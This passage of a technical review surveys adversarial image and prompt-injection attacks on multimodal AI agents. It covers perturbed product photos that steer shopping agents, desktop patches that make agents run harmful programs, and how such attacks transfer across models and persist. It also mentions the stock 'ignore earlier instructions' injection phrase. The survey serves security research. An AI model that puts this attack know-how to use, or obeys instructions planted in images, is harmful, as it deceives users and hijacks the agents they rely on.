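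Attacks also tend to do worse when researchers with a competing attack reimplement them. *WebInject* gives a 97.2% success rate on Llama 3.2, but Dai's version hijacked only 34.4% of descriptions on the same model. In Seip and Hein's shop, Chameleon raised the target product's selection rate from 20.7% to only 31.1%. Researchers have more reason to tune their own attack than someone else's, so the 17.4% figure is a poor guide to the best older methods could achieve. The 70.4% result is more informative because it comes from changing one part of a single attack.

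The headline results are not directly comparable, as the table makes clear:

| Study | Attacker controls | Budget | Tested on | Counted as success | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WebInject* | Whole page | 16/255 | 712 saved or synthetic pages, five open models | Model writes the exact action | 96.3–97.5% |
| Dai and colleagues | About a tenth of the screenshot | Redrawn picture, plus 16/255 on dark pixels | 163 tasks on stored screenshots, four open models | SeeAct matches the exact action to the exact element | 70.2–97.2% |
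| Seip and Hein | One photo, 6.7% of the page | 8/255 | 40 products in a mock shop, four open models | Answer names or points to the product | 83.7% (20.7% unattacked) |
| Wu and colleagues | One image, under 5% of the page | 16/256 | 200 sandbox tasks, agents including some built on GPT-4o | Final state of the site or the agent's answer meets the goal | Up to 67% |
| Han and colleagues | One image of varying size | 16/255 | 2,250 tasks on public sites and in a sandbox, six open models | Browser clicks the attacker's item | 91.9% (zero unattacked) |

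### What the headline figures depend on

Access to weights matters most. All the main results in the table rely on it except some of Wu's, and even Wu's strongest attack on captions used the captioning model's weights. Seip and Hein tried two attacks without the agent's weights, and the agents chose the altered products in 19.7% and 17.6% of trials, slightly less often than the unaltered ones. The high figures therefore apply to agents built on models that anyone can download, or on closely related models.

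The models tested are often old or small. Han's team published in 2026, but two of their six models, LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM, date from 2023. Seip and Hein tested newer models, so their results are better evidence that recent training has not removed the weakness. Size alone did not protect the models that Han's team tested on SeeAct. The largest, with 34 billion parameters, clicked the attacker's item in 86.4% of cases, compared with 92.3% for a model with about 4 billion. These experiments don't establish how a current frontier model would fare against an attacker who had its weights.

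The way tasks were chosen also raises the attack success rates. Wu's team kept tasks that a good agent had completed without an attack, and started each run on a page where the agent would see the altered image. Han's team also required a successful run without an attack, and Seip and Hein replayed a fixed route to the shop. These choices make sense because an image can't influence an agent that never sees it, but the resulting rates apply only once the agent has reached the decision. If an agent got that far in half of its real tasks, a 90% success rate would amount to 45% of all tasks.

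No team uploaded an altered image to a live shop. Han's team came closest by visiting the real websites in a browser that swapped in the altered image locally. This protected other users but bypassed whatever compression, resizing or checks the sites apply to uploads. The team measured its 91.9% success rate on page arrangements it had used to build the images, though the rate fell only modestly on new ones.

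However, Seip and Hein note that attackers can test images on their own copy of the model and upload only the best one. Results in Seip and Hein's shop varied between products with a standard deviation of 21.4 percentage points, so an average over 40 products may understate what a patient seller with several photos to choose from could achieve.

### An experiment in which images alone failed

Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025) were much more sceptical about images in *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*. They built one agent that writes recipes from photos of ingredients and another that writes poems about landscapes. The attacker wanted these agents to do unrelated tasks, such as editing text or judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. An earlier attack that hides the instruction by perturbing an image scored 0% in every setting. Wang, Ying and colleagues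 concluded that models struggle to extract an instruction from an image that contains no text.

Their own attack combined an altered image with written instructions in a document or web page and extra text in the user's command. On the sentiment task, with the instructions in a local document, it succeeded in 84% to 97% of trials. Without the image perturbation, success fell by 6 to 28 percentage points, with an average drop of about 18. Random noise of the same strength did no better than an unaltered image. The perturbation therefore affected the agents, but only by supplementing text that already told them what to do. The attacker could also edit the user's command, which a seller on a shopping site can't do.

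Lack of access to model weights probably explains much of the disagreement with the browser experiments. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know the agent's model, so they compute perturbations on public vision encoders and hope they also work on the agent's model. Seip and Hein's test of a similar method also failed, even though their attacker only wanted the agent to prefer one shirt over another.

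The difficulty of an attack also depends on its goal. An image that changes which of five shirts an agent buys only has to make one option slightly more attractive, because the agent already intends to buy something, whereas an image that makes a recipe writer edit a paragraph has to convey a new task. The two teams described earlier could not match an image's vectors to those of a written sentence, but both succeeded once they used the model's weights to search for an image that produced the output they wanted. The 0% result is therefore good evidence against being able to hide instructions in images without the weights, but it doesn't show that perturbations can never convey a command.

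None of these studies ran a fair test, which would compare images built with and without the agent's weights while keeping the agent and the unrelated task the same.

### Choosing a product and carrying out an unrelated command

The best evidence that one small photo can control an agent comes from choices the agent was about to make anyway. In both Seip and Hein's shop and Han's tests, the user wanted to buy, book or hire something, and the attacker's item was one of the candidates. When Han's team made the altered item visible but irrelevant to the request, the agents chose it in only 1.8% to 3.0% of cases. These images therefore did not act as general commands. However, the team had built them for relevant requests, so the result doesn't rule out a more disruptive photo.

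Dai's attack goes further, since a click on an advertisement can divert the agent from its task. But this attacker controlled more of the page and could redraw the image, and the test used stored screenshots, so the agent's clicks had no consequences. Wu's benchmark includes actions the user never requested, such as posting a review, and checks whether they took place. However, its overall success rates combine these with attacks that only need to make the agent believe something false about a product.

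*WebInject* provides the clearest demonstration that an attacker can choose an agent's action. Besides clicks, the researchers made Phi-4 output commands to drag an object, press a keyboard shortcut or type a request for dangerous information. The model produced the typing command in 97.6% of trials, about as often as the other commands. The test covered one model on synthetic blog pages, gave the attacker control of the whole page, and ended when the model wrote its command, without executing it.

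The attacks on desktop agents described earlier give stronger evidence of real harm. Aichberger's team made an agent run a harmful program, and Liu's team changed files and services on a computer. But those attackers had the weights of a model they could study, and they knew where their image would appear. A seller whose thumbnail moves around a page of rival products is in a much weaker position, and none of these experiments has shown such a thumbnail reliably making an agent run a program.

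## Does one image work across different requests and pages?

An image that works only with one request on one page is a weak threat, because that combination may never recur. To test whether an image works more widely, researchers build it using some requests and pages and try it on others. Their results range from total failure to total success, and much of the difference depends on which changes the attacker allowed for in advance.

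### Universality as an average

Take a fixed image $x$, a set of requests $Q$ and a set of pages $G$. For each request $q$ and page $g$, let $s(x,q,g)$ be the probability that the attack succeeds, under whatever definition of success the researchers use. The image's universality over $Q$ and $G$ is its average success rate:

$$U(x;Q,G)=\frac{1}{|Q|\,|G|}\sum_{q\in Q}\sum_{g\in G}s(x,q,g)$$

Here $|Q|$ and $|G|$ are the numbers of requests and pages. The image stays the same throughout the sum. WebInject computes a new image for each page and request, so its images are not universal in this sense, despite their high success rates.

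The average depends heavily on which requests and pages are included. If an image succeeds with 91% of requests on one page and with none on twelve other pages, its universality is 91% over the first page and 7% over all thirteen. An average can also hide differences between pages. A rate of 90% over ten pages could mean that the image works nine times in ten on every page, or that it always works on nine pages and never on the tenth. In the second case, something about the tenth page stops the attack, which a defender would want to know.

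The image also needs to be tested on new requests and pages. Success on the ones used to build it shows only that the search for a perturbation worked.

### From one screen to many

In *Attacking Multimodal OS Agents with Malicious Image Patches*, the preprint of the desktop-agent study described earlier, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) compared images built for one screen with images built for many. They used an agent running on Llama 3.2 Vision in Windows Agent Arena, Microsoft's test environment for agents that operate a Windows computer. The environment has 154 tasks in 12 areas. The team drew one task from each area for building images and a different one for testing, and made 12 screenshots for each purpose.

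The image, which the team calls a patch, was either the central part of a desktop wallpaper or the picture in the first post of a feed on the social network Bluesky. Between screenshots, the desktop icons around it moved and the Bluesky posts below it changed. In each place, the team tried two harmful behaviours, disrupting the computer and opening a website the user didn't ask for. A trial counted as a success only if the model's output matched the attacker's program exactly.

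The team first built each patch for a single task and a single screenshot. These patches always worked on that combination and often worked with new tasks on the same screenshot. They never worked on new screenshots, even on the desktop, where little had changed except the position of the icons.

The team then built patches using all 144 combinations of the 12 tasks and 12 screenshots. On 144 new combinations, these patches succeeded every time at temperature 0 and in 75% to 90% of trials at temperature 1. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At 0 it always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it picks tokens in proportion to their predicted probabilities.

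| Patch built for | Tested on | Success at temperature 0 | Success at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task and screenshot | The same task and screenshot | 100% | 100% |
| One task and screenshot | New tasks, same screenshot | 57–100% | 31–66% |
| One task and screenshot | Any new screenshot | 0% | 0% |
| 12 tasks and 12 screenshots | New tasks and new screenshots | 100% | 75–90% |
| 12 tasks and 12 screenshots | The same, with different labelling software | 40–98% | 24–71% |
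| 12 tasks and 12 screenshots | A new task and new Bluesky screenshots, after several steps | 42–67% | 38–45% |

A new task probably matters less than a new screenshot because it changes less of the input. The user's request was a tiny part of the about 4,000 tokens of text the model received on the desktop. A new screenshot changes both the picture and the written list of elements that the labelling software produces from it.

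One desktop patch produced its 33-token program in 89% of trials at temperature 1, which requires an average probability of about 99.65% for each token ($0.9965^{33} \approx 0.89$). A change that weakens the patch slightly can therefore lower the success rate a lot. If the average fell to 98%, the success rate would drop to 51%.

The perfect scores come from a narrow range of pages. The wallpaper was the same in every desktop test, and the patch was always uncovered and in the same place. It filled about a seventh of the desktop screen and a ninth of the Bluesky one. Twelve screenshots is also a small sample. A patch that failed on one screen in five would still work on all 12 randomly chosen screens about 7% of the time ($0.8^{12} \approx 0.07$).

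Success fell more under changes that the team had not built the patches for. When they replaced the software that labels the screen's elements, success on new combinations at temperature 0 fell to between 40% and 98%, depending on the patch. In another test, the agent had to open the browser and find Bluesky itself, which took up to ten steps. By then the model's input included a record of those steps, and the two Bluesky patches succeeded on 67% and 42% of new screenshots. One patch had lost a third of its successes and the other more than half, though Aichberger and colleagues call the patches robust in this test. The figures at temperature 1 are even weaker evidence of robustness, because the agent reached the site in only one of five runs.

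Seip and Hein found a similar dependence on the agent's history. When they left out the earlier steps while building product photos for Qwen3-VL, the success rate on a subset of 12 products fell from 98.6% to 80.7%. With system prompts requiring an action without reasoning, it fell from 86.0% to 60.0%.

### When the image moves

None of these desktop tests moved the patch, but Liu and colleagues tried theirs in nine positions. In the position they built it for, the model wrote the attacker's text in 11 of 12 trials. In the other eight, the patch failed in all 96 trials, 12 at each position. This matters little in their setting, where the attacker can control where the image appears, but it would be a serious problem for a seller.

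The way the vision encoder divides a screenshot may be part of the reason. Qwen3-VL, for example, computes one vector from each square of 32 by 32 pixels. Moving an image by a few pixels changes which of its pixels share a square, and so changes every vector the model receives for it.

Web shops make it easier for an attacker to reuse one image across pages because products appear in a limited number of slots. Han and colleagues built their images to work in any of these slots and beside different listings. They then tested the images in new arrangements, with the image in another slot or beside other listings. Compared with the arrangements used to build the images, WebMirage's success rate across five models fell by 1.6 to 4.8 percentage points on shopping, accommodation and tutoring sites, and by 5.2 to 8.1 points on Care.com. The lowest success rate in the new arrangements was 60.9%.

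Older attacks did much worse in the same test. VWA-Adv, which built its image from a single screenshot, succeeded in at most 5.5% of cases on new arrangements. Chameleon, which used varied screenshots but a fixed command, reached at most 12.5%.

WebMirage's success rate fell more in a more controlled test. Han's team selected 420 shopping tasks in which exactly four products suited the request, then varied the neighbouring products and positions, separately and together. Success was 97.4% with one unfamiliar neighbour and 91.4% with three. With the neighbours fixed, it fell from 96.8% with no shift in position to 85.6% with three shifts. When both varied, it was 80.0% with three shifts. Position therefore mattered more than the neighbouring products, even though the team had prepared for both.

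Seip and Hein tested each altered photo in 25 product grids, five for each of the five positions, alongside rival products they had not used to build it. Their average of 83.7% therefore already reflects how well the photos work across different positions and neighbouring products. The photos also overcame Kimi-VL's tendency to pick the first product in the grid. A visible label asking the agent to choose the product left Kimi-VL's selection rate at 20% to 25%, close to chance, but the altered photos raised it to at least 96.5%.

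Neither team has shown that one image works on different kinds of page. Han's team changed only what filled the slots on each page. Seip and Hein assume the attacker knows the shop's grid in advance. Their second site listed accommodation, where a photo of a shirt would never appear. That test shows that the method works on another site, but not that one image works on both.

The experiment also doesn't show whether an image built for one size works at another. Han and colleagues built separate images for each size, so the 62.8% success rate for images that filled 2% of the screenshot comes from images built for that size. A shop might show the same photo as a small thumbnail in its search results and as a large picture on the product page, and shoppers' windows vary in width.

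### Different wording and different wishes

Rewording a request does little to protect an agent. Han's team had GPT-5.5 rewrite each test request in 30 ways and kept the page and the agent's history fixed. The attack's average success rate across three shopping sites and the sandbox shop fell from 94.1% to 89.8%. The team used neither the original test requests nor the rewrites to build the images. However, GPT-4o wrote both the original test requests and the requests used to build the images, so those two sets may have been similar in style. That could explain why the rate fell slightly when GPT-5.5 reworded the test requests.

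Seip and Hein tried four other wordings, some detailed and some casual, and the success rate changed by about one percentage point at most. The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, made more difference on some models. They built the photos with one system prompt and tested them with four others taken from existing agents. On Qwen3-VL, the photos succeeded in 94.4% of trials with new prompts for reasoning followed by an action, and in 80.8% with new prompts for an action alone.

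Temperature hardly mattered on Qwen3-VL, where success with the original system prompt was 93.2% when the model always chose the most probable token and 92.5% at temperature 1. The attack needs the agent to prefer a product but doesn't require exact wording, since the agent can express that preference in many ways. Temperature mattered more on EvoCUA, where success with one type of prompt fell from 79.1% to 65.4%.

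All these tests changed the wording of the request but not what the user wanted. One of Han's requests is for a brightly coloured guitar that isn't too expensive, and all 30 rewrites ask for the same thing. Seip and Hein's requests name a type of product and leave the choice to the agent. Neither test covers a shopper who wants something that the attacker's product plainly lacks, such as a shirt in another colour. The closest evidence is that Han's agents chose the altered item in at most 3.0% of cases when it was irrelevant to the request.

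The desktop patches worked over a much wider range of requests. Aichberger and colleagues tested them on tasks such as starting a timer and tagging holiday photos, and the patch overrode whatever the user had asked for. One image can therefore work across unrelated requests, at least if it is large and the attacker knows where it will appear. The shopping images, which are smaller and can move between slots, have worked reliably only for requests that their product could satisfy.

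### Disrupting an answer and injecting content

A high success rate over many requests doesn't always mean that the attacker controls the answer. Rahmatullaev and colleagues built one image to be universal over a chatbot's questions. Their success rate is the same kind of average as the formula above, without the pages:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(R_i \text{ is unsafe})$$

Here $R_i$ is the model's answer to question $i$, and $I$ is 1 if a separate safety model classifies the answer as unsafe and 0 otherwise. The team built the image to make the model start its answer to any question with an agreeable phrase, then tested it on harmful requests from the SafeBench benchmark.

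Without the image, four open models gave unsafe answers to between 1.9% and 18.5% of these requests. An image built around one fixed phrase raised the range to 20.5% to 48.3%, and one built around several phrases raised it to 65.0% to 93.4%. Such figures depend on the judge. On an earlier set of attacks against one of the models, Phi-3.5, the safety model rated 16.1% of answers unsafe, while the benchmark's own panel of judges rated 3.8% unsafe.

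These results show that one image can weaken safety training across many questions. They are weak evidence that an image could control what an agent buys. In these tests, the harmful subject matter came from the user's question, not the image, whereas a shopper looking for a lamp asks for nothing harmful.

Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, distinguish disruption from injection, a difference that a single success rate can hide. An attack disrupts the answer if the model responds differently than it would have to the clean picture, for example by describing a photo of a dog as a collage of scrambled text. It injects content if the answer contains what the attacker chose, such as the attacker's web address.

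One study used seven short target phrases, including a web address, an advertisement and a false claim about an election. It added perturbations of up to 16/255 to seven pictures (three photos and four screenshots or documents) and asked four small open models 15 ordinary questions about each picture. Because it built the perturbations with three different groups of models, this produced 6,615 pairs of answers, each with one answer about the clean picture and one about the altered version.

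The attack disrupted the answer in 66.4% of pairs. Any trace of the attacker's content appeared in the answer in only 50 pairs (0.756%), and it appeared word for word in two (0.030%). Another 17 answers contained a close variant, such as an account number in place of a card number, and the other 31 were only loosely connected to the target. One of the seven phrases was an instruction to ignore earlier instructions, the classic form of prompt injection, and no trace of it appeared in any of its 945 pairs.

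The disruption figure counts any sizeable change in the text, including changes of wording. A language model acting as judge found a substantial change in meaning in 46.6% of pairs. The figure is also an average across four models. BLIP-2 supplied a third of the pairs and its answers never changed, while the other three models' answers changed in more than 99% of cases. Without BLIP-2, the injection rate would still be only about 1.1%.

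BLIP-2 also explains a trend that Liu and Lao attribute to using more models in the search. Disruption rose from 50.0% with two models to 66.2% with three and 74.7% with four. BLIP-2 was one of the models each time, so its share of the pairs fell from a half to a third and then a quarter, which alone would produce almost exactly these percentages.

Disruption could still harm a browsing agent's user, for example if the agent misreads a page and gives up, but it gives the attacker little control. An agent choosing at random among five lamps would pick the attacker's lamp only a fifth of the time.

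Liu and Lao argue that injection works best on screenshots and documents, because answers about them already tend to contain web addresses and account details. That would put browsing agents at greater risk. In their clearest case, a model asked to extract the text from a screenshot of code instead described a web browser showing the attacker's address. But the full set of 50 traces offers little evidence for this pattern. The four screenshots and documents made up 57% of the pictures and produced only 58% of the traces (29 of 50).

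### What the two-stage method may have lost

The injection rate is surprisingly low compared with the earlier results. Bailey's images made a chatbot write an exact sentence in 99% of trials with half the perturbation budget, and the desktop patches made an agent write whole programs. The rate is most likely low because Liu and Lao didn't optimise the pictures they tested.

They first built a universal image for each target phrase with a version of Rahmatullaev's method. The result looks obviously artificial, so they then used a second method, AnyAttack, to hide its effect in ordinary pictures. A CLIP encoder reduces the universal image to a vector of 768 numbers, and another network turns this vector into faint noise, which they add to a photo or screenshot. The tested models therefore never receive the universal image itself. CLIP vectors record roughly what a picture shows, and there is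 no reason to expect them to preserve the exact pixel pattern that makes a model write a particular phrase.

The same noise also had to work on seven different pictures, as in Moosavi-Dezfooli's experiments with classifiers, but a seller needs to optimise only one photo.

Liu and Lao took all 15 test questions from the pool of 60 they had used to build the images, and they tested each image only on models they had used to build it. The test was therefore easier than the one a seller would face, and neither unfamiliar questions nor unfamiliar models can explain the low rate. This strengthens the case that the conversion to noise lost most of the attacker's content.

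Liu and Lao say that the second stage erases details of the target. They also suggest that injection is harder with some pictures, since an answer about a dog has no natural place for a web address. A directly optimised image would face the same obstacle, but Bailey's results suggest that it can often work anyway. The 0.756% rate is therefore a reasonable estimate for this way of hiding a universal image, but not for a photo that the attacker optimises directly.

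Liu and Lao did not test the universal images before conversion, which would have shown how much the second stage lost. They propose this test for BLIP-2, whose immunity is also hard to interpret. The noise may not suit BLIP-2, or the model may lose the perturbation when it halves the picture's width and height and compresses the result into 32 vectors. If the unconverted images changed BLIP-2's answers, the conversion would explain the immunity. If they didn't, BLIP-2's design might offer some protection, or the search might have favoured models that were easier to attack.

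## Does an image built on one model work on another?

An attacker can't calculate gradients on a closed model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, because the developer keeps the weights private. The attacker can instead build the image on a public model and hope that it also works on the closed one. Private weights offer little protection if this usually works, but if it usually fails, the danger is mainly to agents that run on models anyone can download.

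A seller also doesn't know which agents will visit the shop. Suppose a share $w_m$ of the agents that see a photo run on model $m$, and the photo succeeds on that model with probability $s_m$. Its overall success rate is

$$S=\sum_m w_m s_m$$

If a photo works 90% of the time on the model used by a tenth of the visiting agents, and never on other models, its overall success rate is 9%. That might still be profitable for a seller, since uploading a photo costs almost nothing. How much higher the rate can go depends on how closely the other models are related to the one the attacker used.

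### Fine-tuned and updated versions

Han and colleagues built WebMirage images on one public model and tested them unchanged on others, again counting only clicks that the browser carried out. Between closely related models, the success rate was 81.2% to 93.5%. Images built for Phi-3 Vision worked on its successor, Phi-3.5 Vision, in 88.3% of cases, and images built for CogVLM worked on CogAgent, a related model for operating screens, in 93.5%. These models largely share a vision encoder and prepare images in the same way, so a similar network receives similar input. A developer who updates a model therefore can't assume that an image that worked on the old version will fail on the new one.

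Seip and Hein tested altered product photos on four public models, three derived from Qwen3-VL and one from GLM-4.6V, without giving the attacker access to them. This case matters most for companies that fine-tune a public model and keep the result private. On PEARL, SEA-LION and GLM-4.6V-FDM, success rates were within 2.6 percentage points of those on the original models. On PEARL, for example, the attack succeeded 93.3% of the time with prompts that asked for reasoning and 80.0% with prompts that asked only for an action.

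The exception was NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2, where the same photos succeeded in 57.8% and 35.0% of trials, compared with about 20% for unaltered photos. Seip and Hein suggest that transfer depends on how much fine-tuning changes the original model. This is plausible, but they didn't measure the change, and a company can't work out from four models how much retraining would protect it.

An image built on one model won't necessarily work on another, even if both were trained from the same base model. In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) attacked OS-Atlas and UGround, two models that turn an instruction into screen coordinates. Both started from the public model Qwen2-VL, but separate teams trained them further, and their outputs have different formats. OS-Atlas gives the four coordinates of a box, and the click goes to its centre, while UGround gives a single point.

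The attacker in this study could change the whole screenshot by up to 16/255 and computed a new perturbation for each task. When the goal was a click inside a chosen element, the attack succeeded in 44.86% of cases on OS-Atlas and 62.67% on UGround. On the model the attacker had not used, the rates were 3.37% and 8.71%.

An altered screenshot can evidently make a related model click the wrong place even when it can't control where the model clicks. Causing any wrong click was easier, with success rates of 17.01% from OS-Atlas to UGround and 38.56% in the other direction. A simpler attack only pushes the vision encoder's output away from its usual values. Screenshots altered this way on UGround misled OS-Atlas in 54.72% of cases, compared with 42.21% on UGround itself.

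Coordinates make steering especially hard because these models write each one digit by digit on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and changing the hundreds digit by one moves the click by a tenth of the screen. Seip and Hein's photos don't need to produce an exact output, which may explain why their attack survives fine-tuning better, although the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### One image for several models

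An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses can build one image to work on several. Seip and Hein made one version of each photo for Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL together. The table compares these photos with ones made for one model at a time, using prompts that ask only for an action. In both cases, the attacker had no access to the three fine-tuned models.

| Model tested | Photo for one model | Photo for three models |
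|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 80.8% | 73.5% |
| GLM-4.6V | 78.1% | 62.0% |
| Kimi-VL | 98.9% | 76.1% |
| SEA-LION, from Qwen3-VL | 82.0% | 74.9% |
| Cosmos-Reason2, from Qwen3-VL | 35.0% | 33.8% |
| GLM-4.6V-FDM, from GLM-4.6V | 80.7% | 63.2% |

The joint photo is weaker on every model, but it still raises the rate far above the unattacked 20% to 23% on all except Cosmos-Reason2. In Seip and Hein's own figures, SEA-LION and GLM-4.6V-FDM lose about as much as the models they came from, which doesn't support their claim that fine-tuned versions largely make up for the loss. Cosmos-Reason2 loses little because the attack already had little effect on it.

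These three models come from different developers, so one image can still affect several product lines, as long as the attacker can download a model closely related to each.

Aichberger and colleagues built one desktop patch for three of the four Llama 3.2 vision models. It made each of the three write the harmful program in at least nine cases out of ten, even with random sampling. It failed on the fourth, the 90-billion-parameter base model, even though Meta had trained one of the other three from that model.

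This doesn't necessarily contradict the high rates that Han's team found within model families, because the goals differ. The patch has to produce an exact program, so even a slight loss of strength can make it fail. It did make the program slightly more likely on the fourth model. That model is also a base model, which hasn't had the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Few developers would build an agent on one, so the failure is limited evidence about real products. It also doesn't show that base models are immune, because the patch worked on the smaller base model that the team had included.

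### Why the patterns are specific to a model

A rough calculation shows how a pattern can work on every model that went into it and fail on the next. As before, let $g_i$ be the gradient for colour value $i$, here on the first model, and suppose the attacker moves every value by the full budget $\epsilon$ in the helpful direction. On a second model with gradients $h_i$, the same pattern changes the score by roughly

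$$\epsilon\sum_i h_i\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$$

For simplicity, this estimate assumes that all the gradients are the same size. If the two models' gradients point in the same direction for a share $p$ of the colour values, the pattern keeps a fraction $2p-1$ of its effect. It therefore keeps 90% of its effect on a fine-tuned version whose gradients match on 95% of the values. With an unrelated model, about half would match by chance, and the gains and losses would cancel out.

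Suppose the attacker has three unrelated models and moves each colour value in the direction that works on most of them. For each model, three quarters of the values then move in the right direction, so the pattern has half the effect of one built for that model alone. For a fourth unrelated model, only half the values move in the right direction, so the pattern has no effect on it.

The calculation simplifies real models, whose gradients vary in size and change as the image changes. The gradients of unrelated models also probably align somewhat more than chance would predict. But the calculation fits the main results, in which adding models to the search makes an image work on those models and their relatives, but not on models in general.

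### Unrelated models

The evidence against transfer between unrelated models goes back to work on jailbreaks, inputs that make a model comply with requests it should refuse. Aichberger and colleagues cite two such papers from 2024. Schaeffer and colleagues found that jailbreak images did not work beyond the models used to build them. Those models had a separate vision encoder, like most of the models in the agent experiments. Rando and colleagues found the same limit in early-fusion models, which process images and text in a single network.

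Han's team reached a similar result with agents. When tested on a different model family, their images caused the intended click in only 4.5% to 23.8% of cases. The rate was lowest for images built on Phi-3 Vision and tested on LLaVA-1.5, and highest for images built on LLaVA-1.5 and tested on OpenFlamingo. Confusion alone could explain these rates, since an agent choosing at random among four suitable products would pick the attacker's item a quarter of the time.

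The images also made the attacker's command more probable on every unfamiliar model. Han and colleagues measured the command's negative log-likelihood, which falls as the command becomes more probable, and it fell by 31.6% to 70.0%. On OpenFlamingo it went from 1.305 to 0.392. If these figures are averages per token, like the quantity the team optimised, the typical probability of each token rose from about 27% to 68% ($e^{-1.305}\approx0.27$ and $e^{-0.392}\approx0.68$). On MiniCPM-V 2.5, a relative of the model used to build the image, it rose from 29% to 89%. The gap between 68% and 89% widens over a command of several tokens because the token probabilities multiply.

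The perturbations therefore shifted unrelated models toward the action the attacker wanted, but usually not enough to cause a click. The click rates understate the risk, because a somewhat stronger effect could produce many more clicks.

### Commercial models

Results on commercial models depend on whether the attacker wants to change what the agent says about a picture or what it does. In 2024, Wu's team used photos built on public CLIP encoders to change GPT-4o's captions 38% of the time, but an agent doesn't always follow the captions.

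Seip and Hein tested transfer directly by measuring which product a model chose. They showed photos built for three open models to Gemini-2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano, and both models chose the target product about as often with the altered photo as with the original. Both are among their developers' smaller models. The result doesn't show whether a method designed for transfer would change their choices.

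In *AgentTypo*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) obtained higher success rates with Wu's CLIP method on agents running five older commercial models. With only the image altered, the attack succeeded in 23% of cases on GPT-4o, 22% on GPT-4V, 17% on GPT-4o-mini, 14% on Claude 3 Opus and 12% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A case counted as a success only if all three attempts reached the goal.

These averages combine false statements, such as a wrong colour or email address, with wrong actions, such as adding an item to the cart. A perturbation built without a commercial model's weights can therefore sometimes change what an agent says or does, but the averages don't show how often it changed an action. The same method had no such effect on the open models in Seip and Hein's shop.

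### Readable text as a comparison

Li and colleagues compared the perturbation with their own attack, which writes a readable message on the product photo. In the basic version of their attack, software adjusts the message's look and position until several stand-in models repeat it when they caption the photo. This process doesn't use the agent under attack, so the result is close to a test of transfer.

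The basic version of the text attack succeeded in 32% to 45% of cases across the five commercial models. The perturbation succeeded in 15% to 26%, even when the attacker also inserted the message into the page's text. A more elaborate text attack reached 52% to 75%, but those figures don't measure transfer, because the attacker revised the message after seeing the target agent's responses and could also change the page's text.

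Readable text outperformed the perturbation most when the attacker needed to convey something precise. Li and colleagues got agents to report a false email address in 65% of cases with readable text and in none with the perturbation. A perturbation built on CLIP may be able to suggest a different colour but not a specific address.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the perturbation, which is less reliable on unfamiliar models but hard to see. Li and colleagues limited how much their text changed the photo's appearance, but they acknowledge that high success still requires fairly conspicuous lettering, so a seller who used it would risk shoppers noticing.

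There is good reason to expect words in an image to work across models. Any model that works from screenshots has to read, or it couldn't tell a "buy" button from a "cancel" button, so different companies have trained their networks to have this same skill. A model's response to a particular pattern of noise is an accident of its weights, not something it was trained to do, so a model with different weights will respond to different patterns. Large letters also survive resizing better than a fine pattern does.

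But a model can read an instruction without obeying it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked agents running on 13 models. An attack had to cause a harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The success rate ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B.

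These rates overstate how well a new attack would transfer, because every attack had already worked on at least one model and the rerun included that model. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model before trying it on another. Only about 230 of the attacks involved screenshots. The rest reached the agent as ordinary text, such as in emails or code, so they show how instructions transfer between models but are weak evidence about lettering in a photo.

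The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 44% to 81% of cases on every other model, whichever company had made it. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded in 0% of cases on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in 25% to 64% on weaker models. The transfer of written instructions seems to depend more on how well the target resists instructions from outsiders than on how closely the two models are related, which is the most important factor for perturbations.

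One text template, which presents the task as a simulation with its own control panel, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models after only small changes. No perturbation in the agent experiments has worked across nearly as many scenarios and models.

Zhang and colleagues found that visible pop-ups transfer too, in a setting closer to everyday browsing. Their attacker revised each pop-up until it got past a defence on one agent, then showed the same page to other agents without querying them or changing anything. Pages that had compromised the first agent also compromised others. The transfer test used only attacks that had already succeeded once, so it doesn't measure how likely a newly written pop-up is to work on an agent the attacker has never tested.

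## How long can one image keep its influence?

The success rates so far mostly describe a single encounter between an agent and an image. An image that rarely works can still do damage if it gets many chances, or if one success goes on affecting the agent afterwards. The four kinds of persistence differ in whom they can affect and what ends them:

| What persists | Whom it can affect | What ends it |
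|---|---|---|
| The file on a web page | Each new visitor whose agent sees it | The site removes or alters the file, or agents move to models on which it fails |
| The image in a conversation | One user, for the rest of the conversation | The software drops the image from the model's input |
| An entry in long-term memory | One user's later sessions, or everyone who shares the memory | Someone deletes the entry, newer entries displace it, or the agent no longer retrieves it |
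| Model state computed from the image | Later turns, even after the image has gone | The software discards the state or recomputes it without the image |

### A file that stays online

Suppose a doctored lamp photo succeeds on 1% of visits, and that each visit is independent of the others. If $p$ is the success rate per visit, the chance of at least one success in $n$ visits is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For 100 visits this gives $1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$, or 63%. After 300 visits it is 95%.

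But visits by agents that run on the same model are not independent. These agents receive nearly the same pixels and perform the same calculation, so a photo that failed on the first visit will probably fail on the second. Random sampling, new wording and changes in the page add some variation, though often not much.

In an extreme case, one photo in a hundred works every time and the other 99 never work. The average success rate is 1%, but a seller who uploads one of these photos at random has only a 1% chance of any success, however many agents visit. The expected number of successes in 100 visits is one, the same as if each visit had an independent 1% chance of success. Independent successes would be spread over many sellers' photos, whereas here they would all come from the one photo that works on every visitor.

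An attacker can test images beforehand instead of choosing one at random. The 63% figure is therefore too high for an untested photo shown to a single model, and far too low for a photo that the seller has already seen succeed on that model.

A hosted image file doesn't degrade, and it may still work after a model update, since Han's images usually worked on a close successor. None of the experiments followed an altered photo on a live site for weeks or months, so how long one would keep working is unknown.

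### An image that stays in the conversation

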